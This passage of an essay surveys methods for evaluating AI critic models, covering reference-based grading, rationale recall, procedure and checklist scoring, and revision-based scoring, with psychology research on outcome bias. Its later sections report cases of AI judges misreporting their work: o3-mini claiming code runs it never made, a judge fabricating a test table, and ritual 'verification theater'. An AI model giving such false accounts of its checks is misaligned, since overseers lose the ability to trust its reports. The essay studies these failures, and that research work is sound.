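Lan and colleagues grade the critique as a whole in CriticEval, formerly called CriticBench. The benchmark covers nine tasks: translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat, avoiding harmful answers, two forms of mathematics problem, and coding with and without the results of running the code. It also tests four kinds of critique, called dimensions.

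| Dimension | Score for the written critique | Score for the number, choice or result |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback:** assess one answer | GPT-4's grade from 1 to 10 | Correlation with people's quality scores |
| **Comparison:** choose between two answers | GPT-4's grade from 1 to 10 | Share of pairs judged correctly in both orders |
| **Correction:** revise an answer | GPT-4's grade from 1 to 10, on the five language tasks | Share of mathematics and code revisions that are correct |
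| **Meta-feedback:** assess another critique | None | Correlation with people's scores for that critique |

The written scores depend on reference critiques, which GPT-4 drafted and human annotators revised. The annotators changed about a quarter of the feedback, a third of the comparisons and half of the corrections. Lan and colleagues chose this method because people who write critiques from scratch often overlook serious errors. At test time, GPT-4 reads the question, the solver's answer, the reference critique and the new critique. The prompt sets the reference critique's score at 8 out of 10. GPT-4 compares the two critiques in writing, then grades the new one.

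In one case, the reference lowered GPT-4's grade for a critique from 8 to 2. A user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and the solver returned a long, repetitive list of vegetables and other ingredients. The critic wrote only that the recipe "is not provided". Without the reference, GPT-4 graded this critique 8 because it names the main problem. The reference also explains what koldskål is and points out the repetition and the missing instructions.

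A case similar to the coupon critique involved two Chinese translations of a sentence about a suite for clarinet, violin and piano. Translation A turned the clarinet into a flute. Translation B turned it into a trombone and also called the suite a quartet. The critic preferred A, as the reference did, but said that A had translated the instruments correctly. The critique would get full marks if only its verdict were scored, but GPT-4 gave it a 4.

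Lan and colleagues score the numerical judgments with Spearman's correlation, which compares how the critic and the human annotators rank the answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and the paper multiplies it by 100. Because only the order counts, a critic that rates every answer two points too high can still get a perfect score.

Scoring critics on their verdicts can rank them differently from scoring them on their reasons, because a critic that gives good scores doesn't always explain them well. GPT-3.5's quality scores correlated better with people's than Claude Instant's did (51 against 43), but Claude Instant's written feedback earned a higher grade (5.9 against 5.2).

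However, a half-point difference near the top of the grading scale can correspond to a large difference in usefulness. On mathematics and code, feedback from the open model InternLM2-20B averaged 7.5, compared with 8 for the references. When Llama 2 70B revised answers using InternLM2's feedback, 12% of the revisions were correct, versus 42% when it used the references.

### Matching the critic's reasons to people's reasons

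Wang and colleagues replace the overall grade with a count. They start from HelpSteer3, a collection in which human experts compare two answers and explain their preference. GPT-5 breaks the explanations into separate reasons and discards vague or conflicting remarks. The resulting test has 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven human reasons (4.4 on average). The critic sees the same two answers, lists five reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.

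Another model compares every human reason i with every reason j from the critic and assigns a match score sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the critic makes the same point with the same key evidence. A reason that is missing, contradictory or too vague to locate the problem gets 0. For each comparison k, the method then pairs human reasons with the critic's reasons, using each reason at most once, and keeps the pairing with the highest total:

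Sₖ = the largest possible sum of sᵢⱼ over one-to-one pairings

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

Hₖ is the number of reasons the experts gave for comparison k, and N is the number of comparisons. The result is mean recall, the average share of the experts' reasons that the critic recovers.

In one comparison in the paper, a user wanted powerful ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with the note "count limit 100". Response A offered slogans with hashtags, such as #StressRelief. Response B offered labelled options under a heading that gave their length as fewer than 100 characters. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, chose B, so verdict scoring gives both models full marks.

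| Experts' reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, Tips | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an ad | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| **Share recovered** | **3/4** | **0/4** |

O3-mini gave B credit for its emoji, clear labels and the heading "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the lengths. If the heading had been false, o3-mini would presumably still have preferred B, which is the failure that the argument from generalization predicts. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

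The one-to-one rule limits the credit a critic can earn for a vague reason. Suppose a critic's only reason is "Response A ignores the instructions", and a lenient matching model gives this 0.5 against each of the three complaints about A. If one reason could match several complaints, the critic would score 1.5/4, or 37.5%. Under the one-to-one rule, the reason counts only once, so the critic scores 0.5/4, or 12.5%. The rule would not stop a critic from earning extra credit by repeating the same vague complaint in three wordings. To prevent that, the method relies on its instruction to give vague reasons zero.

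### When the critic finds something the reference lacks

The advertisement example also shows the main difficulty with these methods, which is that they measure agreement with people's reasons rather than soundness. O3 lost a quarter of the marks because it didn't object to hashtags, but whether hashtags suit an ad is a matter of taste. The complaint about length depends on how one reads the request, because the user never said what the limit of 100 should count. The first slogan in A has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them. O3-mini's remark that B labels its options clearly is true, even though no expert listed it. A critic may also name a valid flaw that the reference lacks.

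In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One response assumed that the user meant her minister Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5, acting as critic, objected that the response had overlooked Douglas Hurd, another of her ministers. A human evaluator had also remarked that the man's real first name was Douglas, but the step that extracts reasons discarded the remark as extraneous, so GPT-5 got no credit for the point.

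It lost nothing either, because it recovered all three of the remaining human reasons and recall does not penalise extras. Wang and colleagues could make this reply, and it holds as long as the critic has room on its list. With a limit of five, a reason the experts didn't give takes the place of one that might have matched. Even a perfect critic can score at most 5/7 when the experts gave seven reasons. Wang and colleagues could also reply that they aim to measure agreement with human judgment. That is a good answer for advertisements, where what people value is a large part of what makes one answer better. It is weaker for the code and science questions in the same test, because a bug makes code worse whether or not the annotator saw it.

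MetaCritique handles this problem better because it checks precision against the question, the solver's answer and the reference answer, not the reference critique. A true claim that the reference critique lacks therefore counts in the critic's favour. But recall still measures how much of GPT-4's critique a critic reproduces, and this can distort the ranking. When Sun and colleagues ranked critics with the automated method, the human critics had the highest precision, 83%, but their lower recall left them with an F1 of 64, behind GPT-3.5 and two open critique models. Sun and colleagues accept that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, where many different suggestions can be good.

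Lan and colleagues address the objection in their grading prompt by allowing GPT-4 to score a critique above 8 if it is better than the reference. A critique can therefore be rewarded for a valid point that the reference lacks, but only if GPT-4 recognises the point as valid without help from the reference. They concede that some references could be better, especially in open-ended tasks, where GPT-4's drafts influenced the annotators. They plan to replace a reference whenever a newer model writes a better one.

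Each of these replies has a drawback. If the scoring doesn't limit or penalize extra reasons, a critic can raise its recall by listing everything it can think of. *VeriPhy* (2026), a benchmark in which critics look for flaws in video clips, also matches findings to flaws one-to-one, but every clip in its core set has at least one flaw, and a detector that flags everything gets perfect recall. With a limit or penalty, reporting a flaw that the annotators missed can lower the critic's score.

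Planting the flaw is one way to get a more reliable answer key. Ebadian and colleagues know exactly what they changed in each proposal. They audited the model's reasons in 8,781 choices where it had picked the sounder proposal in only one of the two orders. In 85.5% of these, the model named the planted flaw and explained it correctly. In nearly all the rest, it pointed to the right part of the proposal but gave a different reason. The audit had a separate label for valid flaws other than the planted one, but no choice received it.

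That zero is weak evidence about ordinary reviews, because the two proposals are the same except for the planted change, so any other flaw would be in both and could not favour either. Planted flaws can also be debatable. Human reviewers' judgments imply that about 86% of the pairs are valid, and in most of the doubtful cases the reviewers thought the altered design was different but not clearly worse.

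When work has no matched original, somebody has to examine the findings that match nothing in the answer key. There can be many of these. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) plants defects in software for agents to find, and only 10% of the reports from one DeepSeek model matched a planted defect. The other reports could still be valid, since the software may have defects that nobody planted, so the benchmark separately analyzes whether unmatched reports are valid.

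The most direct method is to have people judge every reported issue on its merits, without an answer key. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies this method to critics of software design diagrams, which reported 428 issues in 60 reviews. Annotators found 64% of the issues from GPT-5.3-Codex valid, compared with 36% from GPT-5 mini. With this method, a valid issue gets full credit even if nobody had thought of it before. But the annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the issues, and without a list of known flaws, there is no way to tell from their labels how many the critics missed.

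## The case for scoring whether the critic followed a review procedure

Procedure scoring needs a list of checks instead of a list of flaws, and an expert can write the checks before the critic sees any work. The evaluator then looks at what the critic did, for example whether it ran the tests or opened a cited source, and ignores the verdict.

Scoring whether a critic followed the procedure is different from scoring whether its reasons are sound. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, a function meant to find words of prime length passes every unit test but misses words of eleven letters. Suppose three critics review this function, and the prescribed procedure is to run all the unit tests.

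| Critic | Verdict | Reasons | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every test, sees them pass and returns "correct" | Wrong | True, but miss the flaw | Followed |
| Runs nothing and guesses "incorrect" | Right | None | Skipped |
| Runs nothing, reads the code and points out that 11 is missing | Right | Sound | Skipped |

The first critic gets full marks for procedure but misses the bug, while the third writes the best critique and gets no marks. Defenders of procedure scoring can accept both results because they want to know how a critic will do over many reviews. They can also reply that the first critic did its job and the procedure is at fault. The procedure needs a test with longer words, and replacing the critic wouldn't fix that.

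### Why not wait for the outcome?

Luck plays a large part in any single verdict. Suppose one critic always runs the tests and catches 80% of flawed programs, and another often skips them and catches 70%. An evaluator comparing their hit rates needs about 150 flawed programs per critic for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. If 5% of programs are flawed, that means about 3,000 reviews per critic. An evaluator who reads a log of the critics' actions can see the skipped tests within a few reviews.

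Rare flaws are harder still. If a certain security hole occurs once in 1,000 programs, a critic that never looks for it has a 61% chance of reviewing 500 programs without encountering it, which would make its record on that flaw look perfect.

Other outcomes become known only years later, or never. Gritta and colleagues point out that the right answer to a research question can change over time, while steps such as planning a search or reading a document recur from task to task. A checklist may therefore stay valid longer than an answer key, though they recommend revising the checklist as tools change.

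A procedure score also shows a developer what to fix. A developer who learns that the critic skipped the tests in 30 of 100 reviews knows which step to correct, which a hit rate of 70% would not reveal. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the same argument in health care, where clinicians can use process measures to see which of their practices to change.

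Procedure scoring assumes that the checks help critics catch flaws. If critics that run the checks do no better than critics that skip them, the score measures only obedience. Someone has to use outcomes to confirm, at least once, that the checks help, so procedure scoring reduces the need for an answer key but doesn't remove it.

### How outcomes distort judgments of a decision

People who assess a decision find it hard to ignore how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students fifteen descriptions of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. His physician went ahead with the operation. On average, the students rated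 the same decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

The decision was equally good both times. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, the operation gives an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it.

Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%. This probably understates the effect, because each student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their first rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The gap was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said the outcome should not count, it was still 0.64, although that estimate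 has a wide margin of error.

An evaluator who knows that a critic's verdict was right will probably grade the review behind it too generously. This is a reason to grade the procedure, or the reasons, before looking at the answer key. Neither experiment tested whether models acting as graders have the same bias.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. When we know little about what a decision maker knew, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision. We can also learn the probabilities from the outcomes of many similar decisions. Participants in their study already had every relevant probability, so the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. An evaluator who has a full log of the critic's actions, and knows how well each check works, is in roughly the same position. An evaluator who sees only the finished critique should give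 the verdict more weight.

### Holding people to a process or to results

Psychologists have also studied how people work when they expect to answer for their methods or for their results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) defined accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. The laboratory research they reviewed tends to favour accountability for process. In one such experiment, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge probabilities about the attitudes of others. Some participants expected an interview about how they had reached their judgments, while others could earn a bonus for accuracy. The process group was better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely turned out true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared pressure for results alone to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, since it gives no guidance on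 how.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these laboratory findings apply to real organisations. An interview may signal respect that a cash bonus does not, which could explain part of the benefit. The participants also didn't know which methods the interviewer would approve of, so their safest course was to think the problem through from several sides. Organisations normally tell staff which methods they want, and staff can then conform without much thought. Explaining a judgment to an audience with unknown views is more like having one's reasons scored than like following a published checklist, so the experiments support procedure scoring less than the word "process" suggests. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but sometimes only moves them towards the views of their audience.

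The benefit also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgment on simple tasks but not on complex "configural" tasks, in which the clues matter in combination. In code review, finding a missing check for empty input is like a simple task. Finding two changes that break the program only in combination is more like a configural one, and a checklist that goes through the changes one at a time could miss the problem.

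Other results are weaker or negative. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found the null result its title states. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made them worse.

A much longer experiment supported scoring outcomes. From August 2014 to June 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US government forecasting tournament, had 1,850 volunteers make forecasts on 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The project randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or an equal mix of the two, and gave all three groups the same training in good practice. Half of the process score came from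 measures of diligence, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited, which the researchers chose because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations.

The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament, although the difference between individual forecasters was small. The process group wrote more convincing explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of readings of the process group's explanations, against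 8.2% for the outcome group's, but those changes improved accuracy no more than the others did.

According to the sample feedback letter for the process group, printed in the study's *Appendix*, the project will judge forecasters on accuracy. This casts some doubt on the comparison. The wording may be a copying error, but if the letter went out as printed, the process group had mixed instructions.

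All of these experiments concern how people behave when they expect to be scored. A finished model doesn't change because somebody scores it, so the findings apply to critics mainly when developers put the checklist in the prompt or use the score in training. For those cases, the tournament is a warning against scoring process alone when clear outcomes are plentiful, as they were for its forecasters, who saw about three questions resolved each month. It provides no evidence on what works when outcomes are rare or late, where procedure scoring has the most to offer.

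### A compliance score for agents

For research agents, Gritta and colleagues turn the judge model's answers to their yes-or-no checklist into a compliance score:

compliance = questions answered yes / all questions

weighted compliance = weight of the questions answered yes / total weight

The weighted version penalises risky omissions more heavily. In one task, the agent had to find the Formula 1 race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen said "leave me alone, I know what I'm doing", then add up the points of all drivers there who were older than 28. The checklist has twelve questions, including whether the agent searched for the race, opened a page about it and used a code interpreter for the sum.

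The study covered 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and five new tasks whose answers could not have leaked onto the internet. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Agent | GAIA: weighted compliance | GAIA: correct answers | New tasks: weighted compliance | New tasks: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 5 of 15 | 79.6 | 3 of 5 |
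| o3-mini | 44.3 | 6 of 15 | 39.7 | 2 of 5 |

On GAIA, o3-mini had by far the lowest compliance but solved one more task than GPT-4.1-mini. This shows that compliance and task success measure different things, though with so few tasks it is no evidence that compliance is useless. Gritta and colleagues recommend closely examining cases where the two diverge, since the cause could be a shortcut, a bad checklist or a good new way of doing the task.

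The Formula 1 task shows how much scores depend on the weights. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer, 46, but added the points without the code interpreter and scored 84. GPT-4.1-mini named the wrong drivers, gave a wrong answer and scored 97. The scoring therefore penalized adding up five drivers' points unaided about five times as heavily as picking the wrong drivers. Gritta and colleagues deliberately set heavy penalties for tool violations to protect the integrity of the information, though it is hard to see what the penalty protects when the sum is this small. They leave the weighting to experts in each field.

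The score would need several changes to work for a critic. Three of the twelve Formula 1 questions concern whether the agent reached the right intermediate result, such as the correct race. The equivalent question for a critic would be whether it named the right flaw, which would score its reasons rather than its procedure. Without such questions, the checklist would no longer depend on the work being reviewed, so one list could serve for many code reviews.

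A critic may also have good reason to stop early. One failing test is enough for the verdict "incorrect", and a critic that stops there should lose marks only if the user wanted a complete list of flaws. The evaluator also needs a log of what the critic did, but many critics only read and write text. Even with a log, the choice of grader matters. As the grader, o3-mini agreed with people on only 74% of the questions for the new tasks, compared with 98% for GPT-4.1.

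### Correct verdicts without any checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to scoring a critic's procedure. A solver answers a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is correct. In some versions the judge also reads the solver's defence of its answer, an opening statement from another model that agrees or disagrees with the solver, or a full debate between the two. The judge is a critic because it reviews the solver's work and returns a verdict with reasons. One printed transcript includes instructions for the judge to trace the program on at least one example and not simply to trust either side.

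The study sorts the judges' written reasoning into four modes.

| Mode | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own work, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample |
| Shortcut | Repeats a participant's claim as if it were a check, or goes along with the other models |
| Frame inheritance | Checks the answer against the solver's reading of the problem instead of the problem itself |
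| Rationalisation | Constructs a plausible argument for a wrong verdict |

An evaluator can recognise a shortcut without knowing whether the verdict is right. But rationalisation by definition leads to a wrong verdict, so a procedure score that used this label would need an answer key.

The results for gpt-oss-20B, which judged programs by the larger gpt-oss-120B, show how far procedure and verdict can come apart.

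| What the judge reads | Correct verdicts reached by verification | Wrong verdicts, out of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's answer | 67% | 16.7% |
| The answer and the solver's defence | 82% | 18.1% |
| The answer and the other model's opening | 16% | 18.0% |
| The full debate | 31% | 16.9% |

Once another model's opinion was available, this judge mostly stopped checking, even when its verdict was correct. Scoring only the verdicts would reveal almost none of this change, because the error rate hardly moved. An even weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, sometimes rejected flawed programs without doing the work needed to justify the rejection. The reviewer labelled between 30% and 75% of its correct rejections "lucky", depending on the version.

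The shortcuts left the error rate unchanged in this experiment and probably did little harm, because the other model was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the judge copied a worse or deliberately misleading source, it could reach more wrong verdicts, and a verdict score from this experiment would not reveal this risk.

Another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, made checks in at least 94% of the cases it judged correctly. Its error rate fell from 19.5% with the solver's defence to 12.1% with the debate. But it also had better advice from the solver's opponent, so the study cannot separate the value of that advice from the value of checking.

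Claude Opus assigned the modes, and nobody has yet compared its labels with human ones. For the programming problems, it read about 20 transcripts for each of the four combinations of answer (right or wrong) and verdict (right or wrong). Elasky and colleagues therefore trust the large contrasts more than the exact rates, which seems right.

### Checks as ritual

A critic could carry out every required check and ignore the findings. Patil and colleagues describe the human version, in which employees follow the accepted procedure and then use it to excuse poor results.

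Elasky and colleagues found a clear case among the models, in which a judge reviewed the same program twice. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. It accepted any total of n or more, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge first traced the problem's three examples and one trivial case, ticked off a list of properties and passed the program. The reviewer called this "verification theater". After another model objected that the lower limit was wrong, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5 and rejected the program. Both reviews would satisfy the instruction to trace an example.

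Checklists can encourage this behaviour. In one of Gritta and colleagues' tasks, the first checklist question is whether the agent used a search tool to find out which fish appears in *Finding Nemo*. A model that already knows it is a clownfish loses a mark unless it runs the search anyway. Gritta and colleagues also warn that even the best judge models can miss needless tool use.

Some evidence from people supports procedure scoring. The forecasters in the tournament reported which guidelines they had used for each forecast, and the *Appendix* uses these reports to test for "ritualistic box checking". People who reported using more guidelines were more accurate, and this relationship was about equally strong in all three groups. It should have been weak in the process group if its members had ticked the boxes without using the guidelines. But these are self-reports, and better forecasters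 may simply use more guidelines. The process group's explanations were also rated more useful, largely because they were longer and applied more of the guidelines.

Another reply is to require checks that are harder to fake. Instead of "trace an example", the procedure could require an input that doesn't appear in the problem, with the expected and actual results. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for tests of this kind, but requiring them can backfire. Their original instructions required a concrete failing input before the judge could reject a program. In one case, the solver and the other model both correctly described how a program worked, and the judge overruled them with an invented bug. The line just above the supposed error prevents it. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to find a counterexample encouraged the judge to invent the bug.

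An evaluator can catch such inventions by running the program on the proposed input. This is a good safeguard, but it is a form of reason scoring because it tests whether the critic's objection is true. To guard more firmly against checks done only as ritual, an evaluator has to look more at what the checks found.

### Whether the written account can be trusted

When a critic has no tools, the account it writes is the only record of its procedure. Researchers call such an account faithful if it describes what produced the verdict.

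Some accounts are false. In Gritta and colleagues' study, o3-mini sometimes wrote as if it had run code when it had made no such call. In the debate study, one program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the other model pointed to this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of tests in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program has no such rule, but the judge passed it with a stated confidence of 0.99. An evaluator who read only the critique would record that the judge had tested the case of zero.

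An account can also be unfaithful when every statement in it is true, as with the critic that judges by length and then cites accuracy. Elasky and colleagues' labels miss this because they describe what the judges wrote. The labels also count a bare verdict as a shortcut, although the model may have done the check in reasoning that the provider doesn't return. The 16% in the table above is therefore the rate at which the judge showed its checking.

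Another result from the same judge is further reason for caution. When the full debate replaced the solver's defence, the rate of verification among its correct verdicts fell from 82% to 31%, but 92% of its verdicts stayed the same. Perhaps most of the programs are easy to judge, so checking and deferring usually lead to the same answer. Or perhaps the written reasoning had little to do with the verdict in either version.

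If a critic has tools, logs can show whether it ran the checks it claims to have run. Gritta and colleagues instruct their judge model to look up every claimed tool call in the record. An intention to use a tool doesn't count, and a step fails if all the tools it relied on crashed. This exposes made-up test runs, but a real log entry doesn't show that the result influenced the verdict. To find out, an evaluator could replace a passing test report with a failing one and run the critic again. If the critic neither changes its verdict nor questions the report, the test probably played no part in its decision.

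## The case for scoring what the critique changes

Effect scoring gives full marks to the genuine critique and none to the coupon critique, because only the genuine one leads the solver to the right price. The evaluator needs a key for the final answers, but no list of flaws or checklist.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a critique is a means to better work, so it should be judged by whether the work revised in response to it is correct. They were motivated partly by a human audit of CriticBench critiques, which found poor analyses behind correct verdicts. Their approach also credits a critic for finding a real flaw that no annotator thought of, if fixing it makes the answer right, whereas scoring against a reference critique might not.

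### How RealCritic closes the loop

Tang and colleagues borrow a distinction from control theory. A heater on a timer is an open-loop system, because it runs whatever the temperature. A heater with a thermostat is closed-loop, because the result feeds back into the system. Verdict scoring is open-loop in this sense, since nothing connects the critique to what happens to the work afterwards. In RealCritic, a model reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The benchmark scores the final answer of that correction:

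score = E[1(corrected answer is right)], with (critique, correction) ~ P(x, s, I)

Here x is the question, s the proposed solution, I the instructions, and P the distribution of what the model writes. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the corrected answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of questions with a right corrected answer. The critique affects the score only through the correction that the same model writes next.

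The 2,093 questions come from eight public collections. Five contain mathematics problems: GSM8K (school level), MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench (Olympiad level). The other three contain multiple-choice questions, mostly on science: ARC-Challenge, MMLU-STEM and GPQA (graduate level). About half of the proposed solutions are right. Tang and colleagues took each wrong solution from the strongest model that had failed the question, because that model usually writes out enough reasoning for a critic to find the error. They took each right solution from the weakest model that had succeeded, because its steps are often muddled and harder to approve.

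The benchmark has three settings. In cross-critique, the model reviews ready-made solutions. In self-critique, it first solves the problem and then reviews its own solution. In the iterative setting, it repeats the review over several rounds.

The published results cover six models from 2024. Newer models are better, so the scores are more useful for seeing how the method behaves than for choosing a critic.

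| Model | Solves alone | Revises its own solution | Revises others' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

A critic that approved every solution, and so changed none of them, would score about 50 in the last column. All six models scored above that on average, but all six scored below it on GPQA.

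Five of the six models got worse when they reviewed their own work. The sixth, o1-mini, which is built to reason at length before it answers, gained 3.3 points. But that gain depends on ARC and College Math. On the other six collections, self-critique lowered o1-mini's score by 2.9 points on average. Its first answers scored only 68.1 on ARC and 20.1 on College Math, while every other model scored above 86 and 40 respectively. A model that solves 81% of the MATH problems should do better than that on ARC, and a formatting problem in its first answers might explain the low score.

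In the iterative setting, three of the models got steadily worse from round to round, while o1-mini kept most of its advantage. At the start of each new round, the model is asked whether it is sure its critique is correct. This question adds doubt but no evidence, so part of the decline may come from models abandoning right answers under pressure.

### One critic, two solvers

A critique can lead a solver to spoil a right answer as well as fix a wrong one. Suppose a solver gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. After reading the critic's comments, it fixes 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 120 right answers and loses 70, so it ends with 750. If a better solver starts with 900 right answers and responds to the same critic at the same rates, it gains 40, loses 90 and ends with 850.

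In general, if a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the solver fixes and k the share of right answers that it breaks, then

net change = (1 − a) × r − a × k

and the critic helps only while a is below r / (r + k). With r = 0.4 and k = 0.1, the break-even point is 80%. The critic from the earlier tables, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, would produce exactly these figures if the solver repaired half of the flaws that the critic caught and spoiled every sound answer that it flagged. A solver that checked each objection before acting on it would break fewer answers, so r and k describe the pair and not the critic alone.

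We can estimate the break-even point for three of the models in RealCritic, because Tang and colleagues also tested them on sets containing only wrong solutions. The models fixed between 37.5% and 41.5% of these solutions, averaged over the eight collections. If they fixed the same share in the mixed sets, their scores in the last column imply that they broke between 20% and 30% of the right solutions. The break-even points would then lie between 58% and 65%. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, since Tang and colleagues deliberately chose right solutions with muddled steps. They still give a good reason to report r and k separately. Anyone who knows both can work out the net effect for their own solver, but a single score after revision applies only to a set with the same share of right answers.

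### Did the critique do the work?

The main objection to RealCritic is that the model may solve the problem from scratch without using its critique. The same model writes the critique and the revision, so a good solver can score well even if its critique is worthless. In the table above, four of the six models scored higher when they solved the questions alone than when they reviewed someone else's solution, so they could have raised their cross-critique scores by ignoring that solution.

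One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction used the critique. Two people each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, a third takes 24 minutes, and the problem is to find how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The first solution rounded each person's total down to whole lawns and got 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. The critique correctly objects that they work together, so the half-finished lawns count. Fixing the error takes one line, 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10. The correction instead works out that the three mow one lawn every 12 minutes, and so 10 in two hours. This is a complete solution that a model could have written without noticing the rounding error.

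Tang and colleagues took two precautions against this problem. They prompt the model to stop at the first error, keep the steps before it and continue from there. They also designed a check in which another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rejects responses that solve the problem before criticising the solution, or that name errors and then evade them instead of fixing them. Experts reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% complied, so the researchers left the check out of the regular scoring.

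This protection is weaker than one would expect from the 98% figure. The check covers the order and form of the text, while the objection concerns what caused the right answer. The prompt also requires recalculation at every step, so a model can follow the format perfectly and still solve the whole problem inside its critique. o1-mini also does much of its reasoning before the visible text begins.

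A control would do more. The evaluator can give the same reviser the same solutions under several conditions:

| What the reviser receives | What its accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| The solution and a request to revise it | What the reviser can do without help |
| The same, with a critique taken from another solution | The effect of receiving any criticism at all |
| The same, with only the critic's verdict | What the verdict adds |
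| The same, with the full critique | What the verdict and reasons add together |

The critique's contribution is then the accuracy in the last row minus the accuracy in the first. The random critique has to be plausible, though, because the reviser will presumably ignore a critique about razors when the problem is about lawns.

Lan and colleagues' revision experiment, described earlier, included the most important of these controls, a plain request to improve the answer. Compared with that control, revisions based on the models' own critiques scored 1.4 points lower, and revisions based on critiques corrected by people scored 29.3 points higher. For a critic that advises people, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, the matching control is a person who reviews the same work unaided.

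Another precaution is to use separate models for critique and revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), "actor" models write the answers and revise them after a critic has commented. The critic therefore can't fix errors during the revision that it left out of its critique. It can still solve the problem itself and put the answer in the critique for the actor to copy. An evaluator could delete the answer before passing the critique on, but whether that is fair depends on the use. If a developer wants working code, a ready-made fix is useful and should count in the critic's favor. Deleting the answer makes more sense when someone needs a critic for work that the critic couldn't do itself, because they would learn little from a test in which it supplied the answers.

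### What developers do with review comments

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no answer key for the final answers, and the easiest effect to observe is whether people act on what the critic says. In code review, four recent studies found that they do so between 1% and 73% of the time. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) followed up comments from four older tools that run automatically on GitHub. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers across 300 projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewer, and *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex.

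| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Kuang and colleagues | A later change to the file carries out at least part of a specific suggestion | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code enters the codebase | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Lin, Liang and colleagues | The developer accepts the comment, with a code change or a new ticket | 36.4% | Not measured |
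| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% | Not measured |

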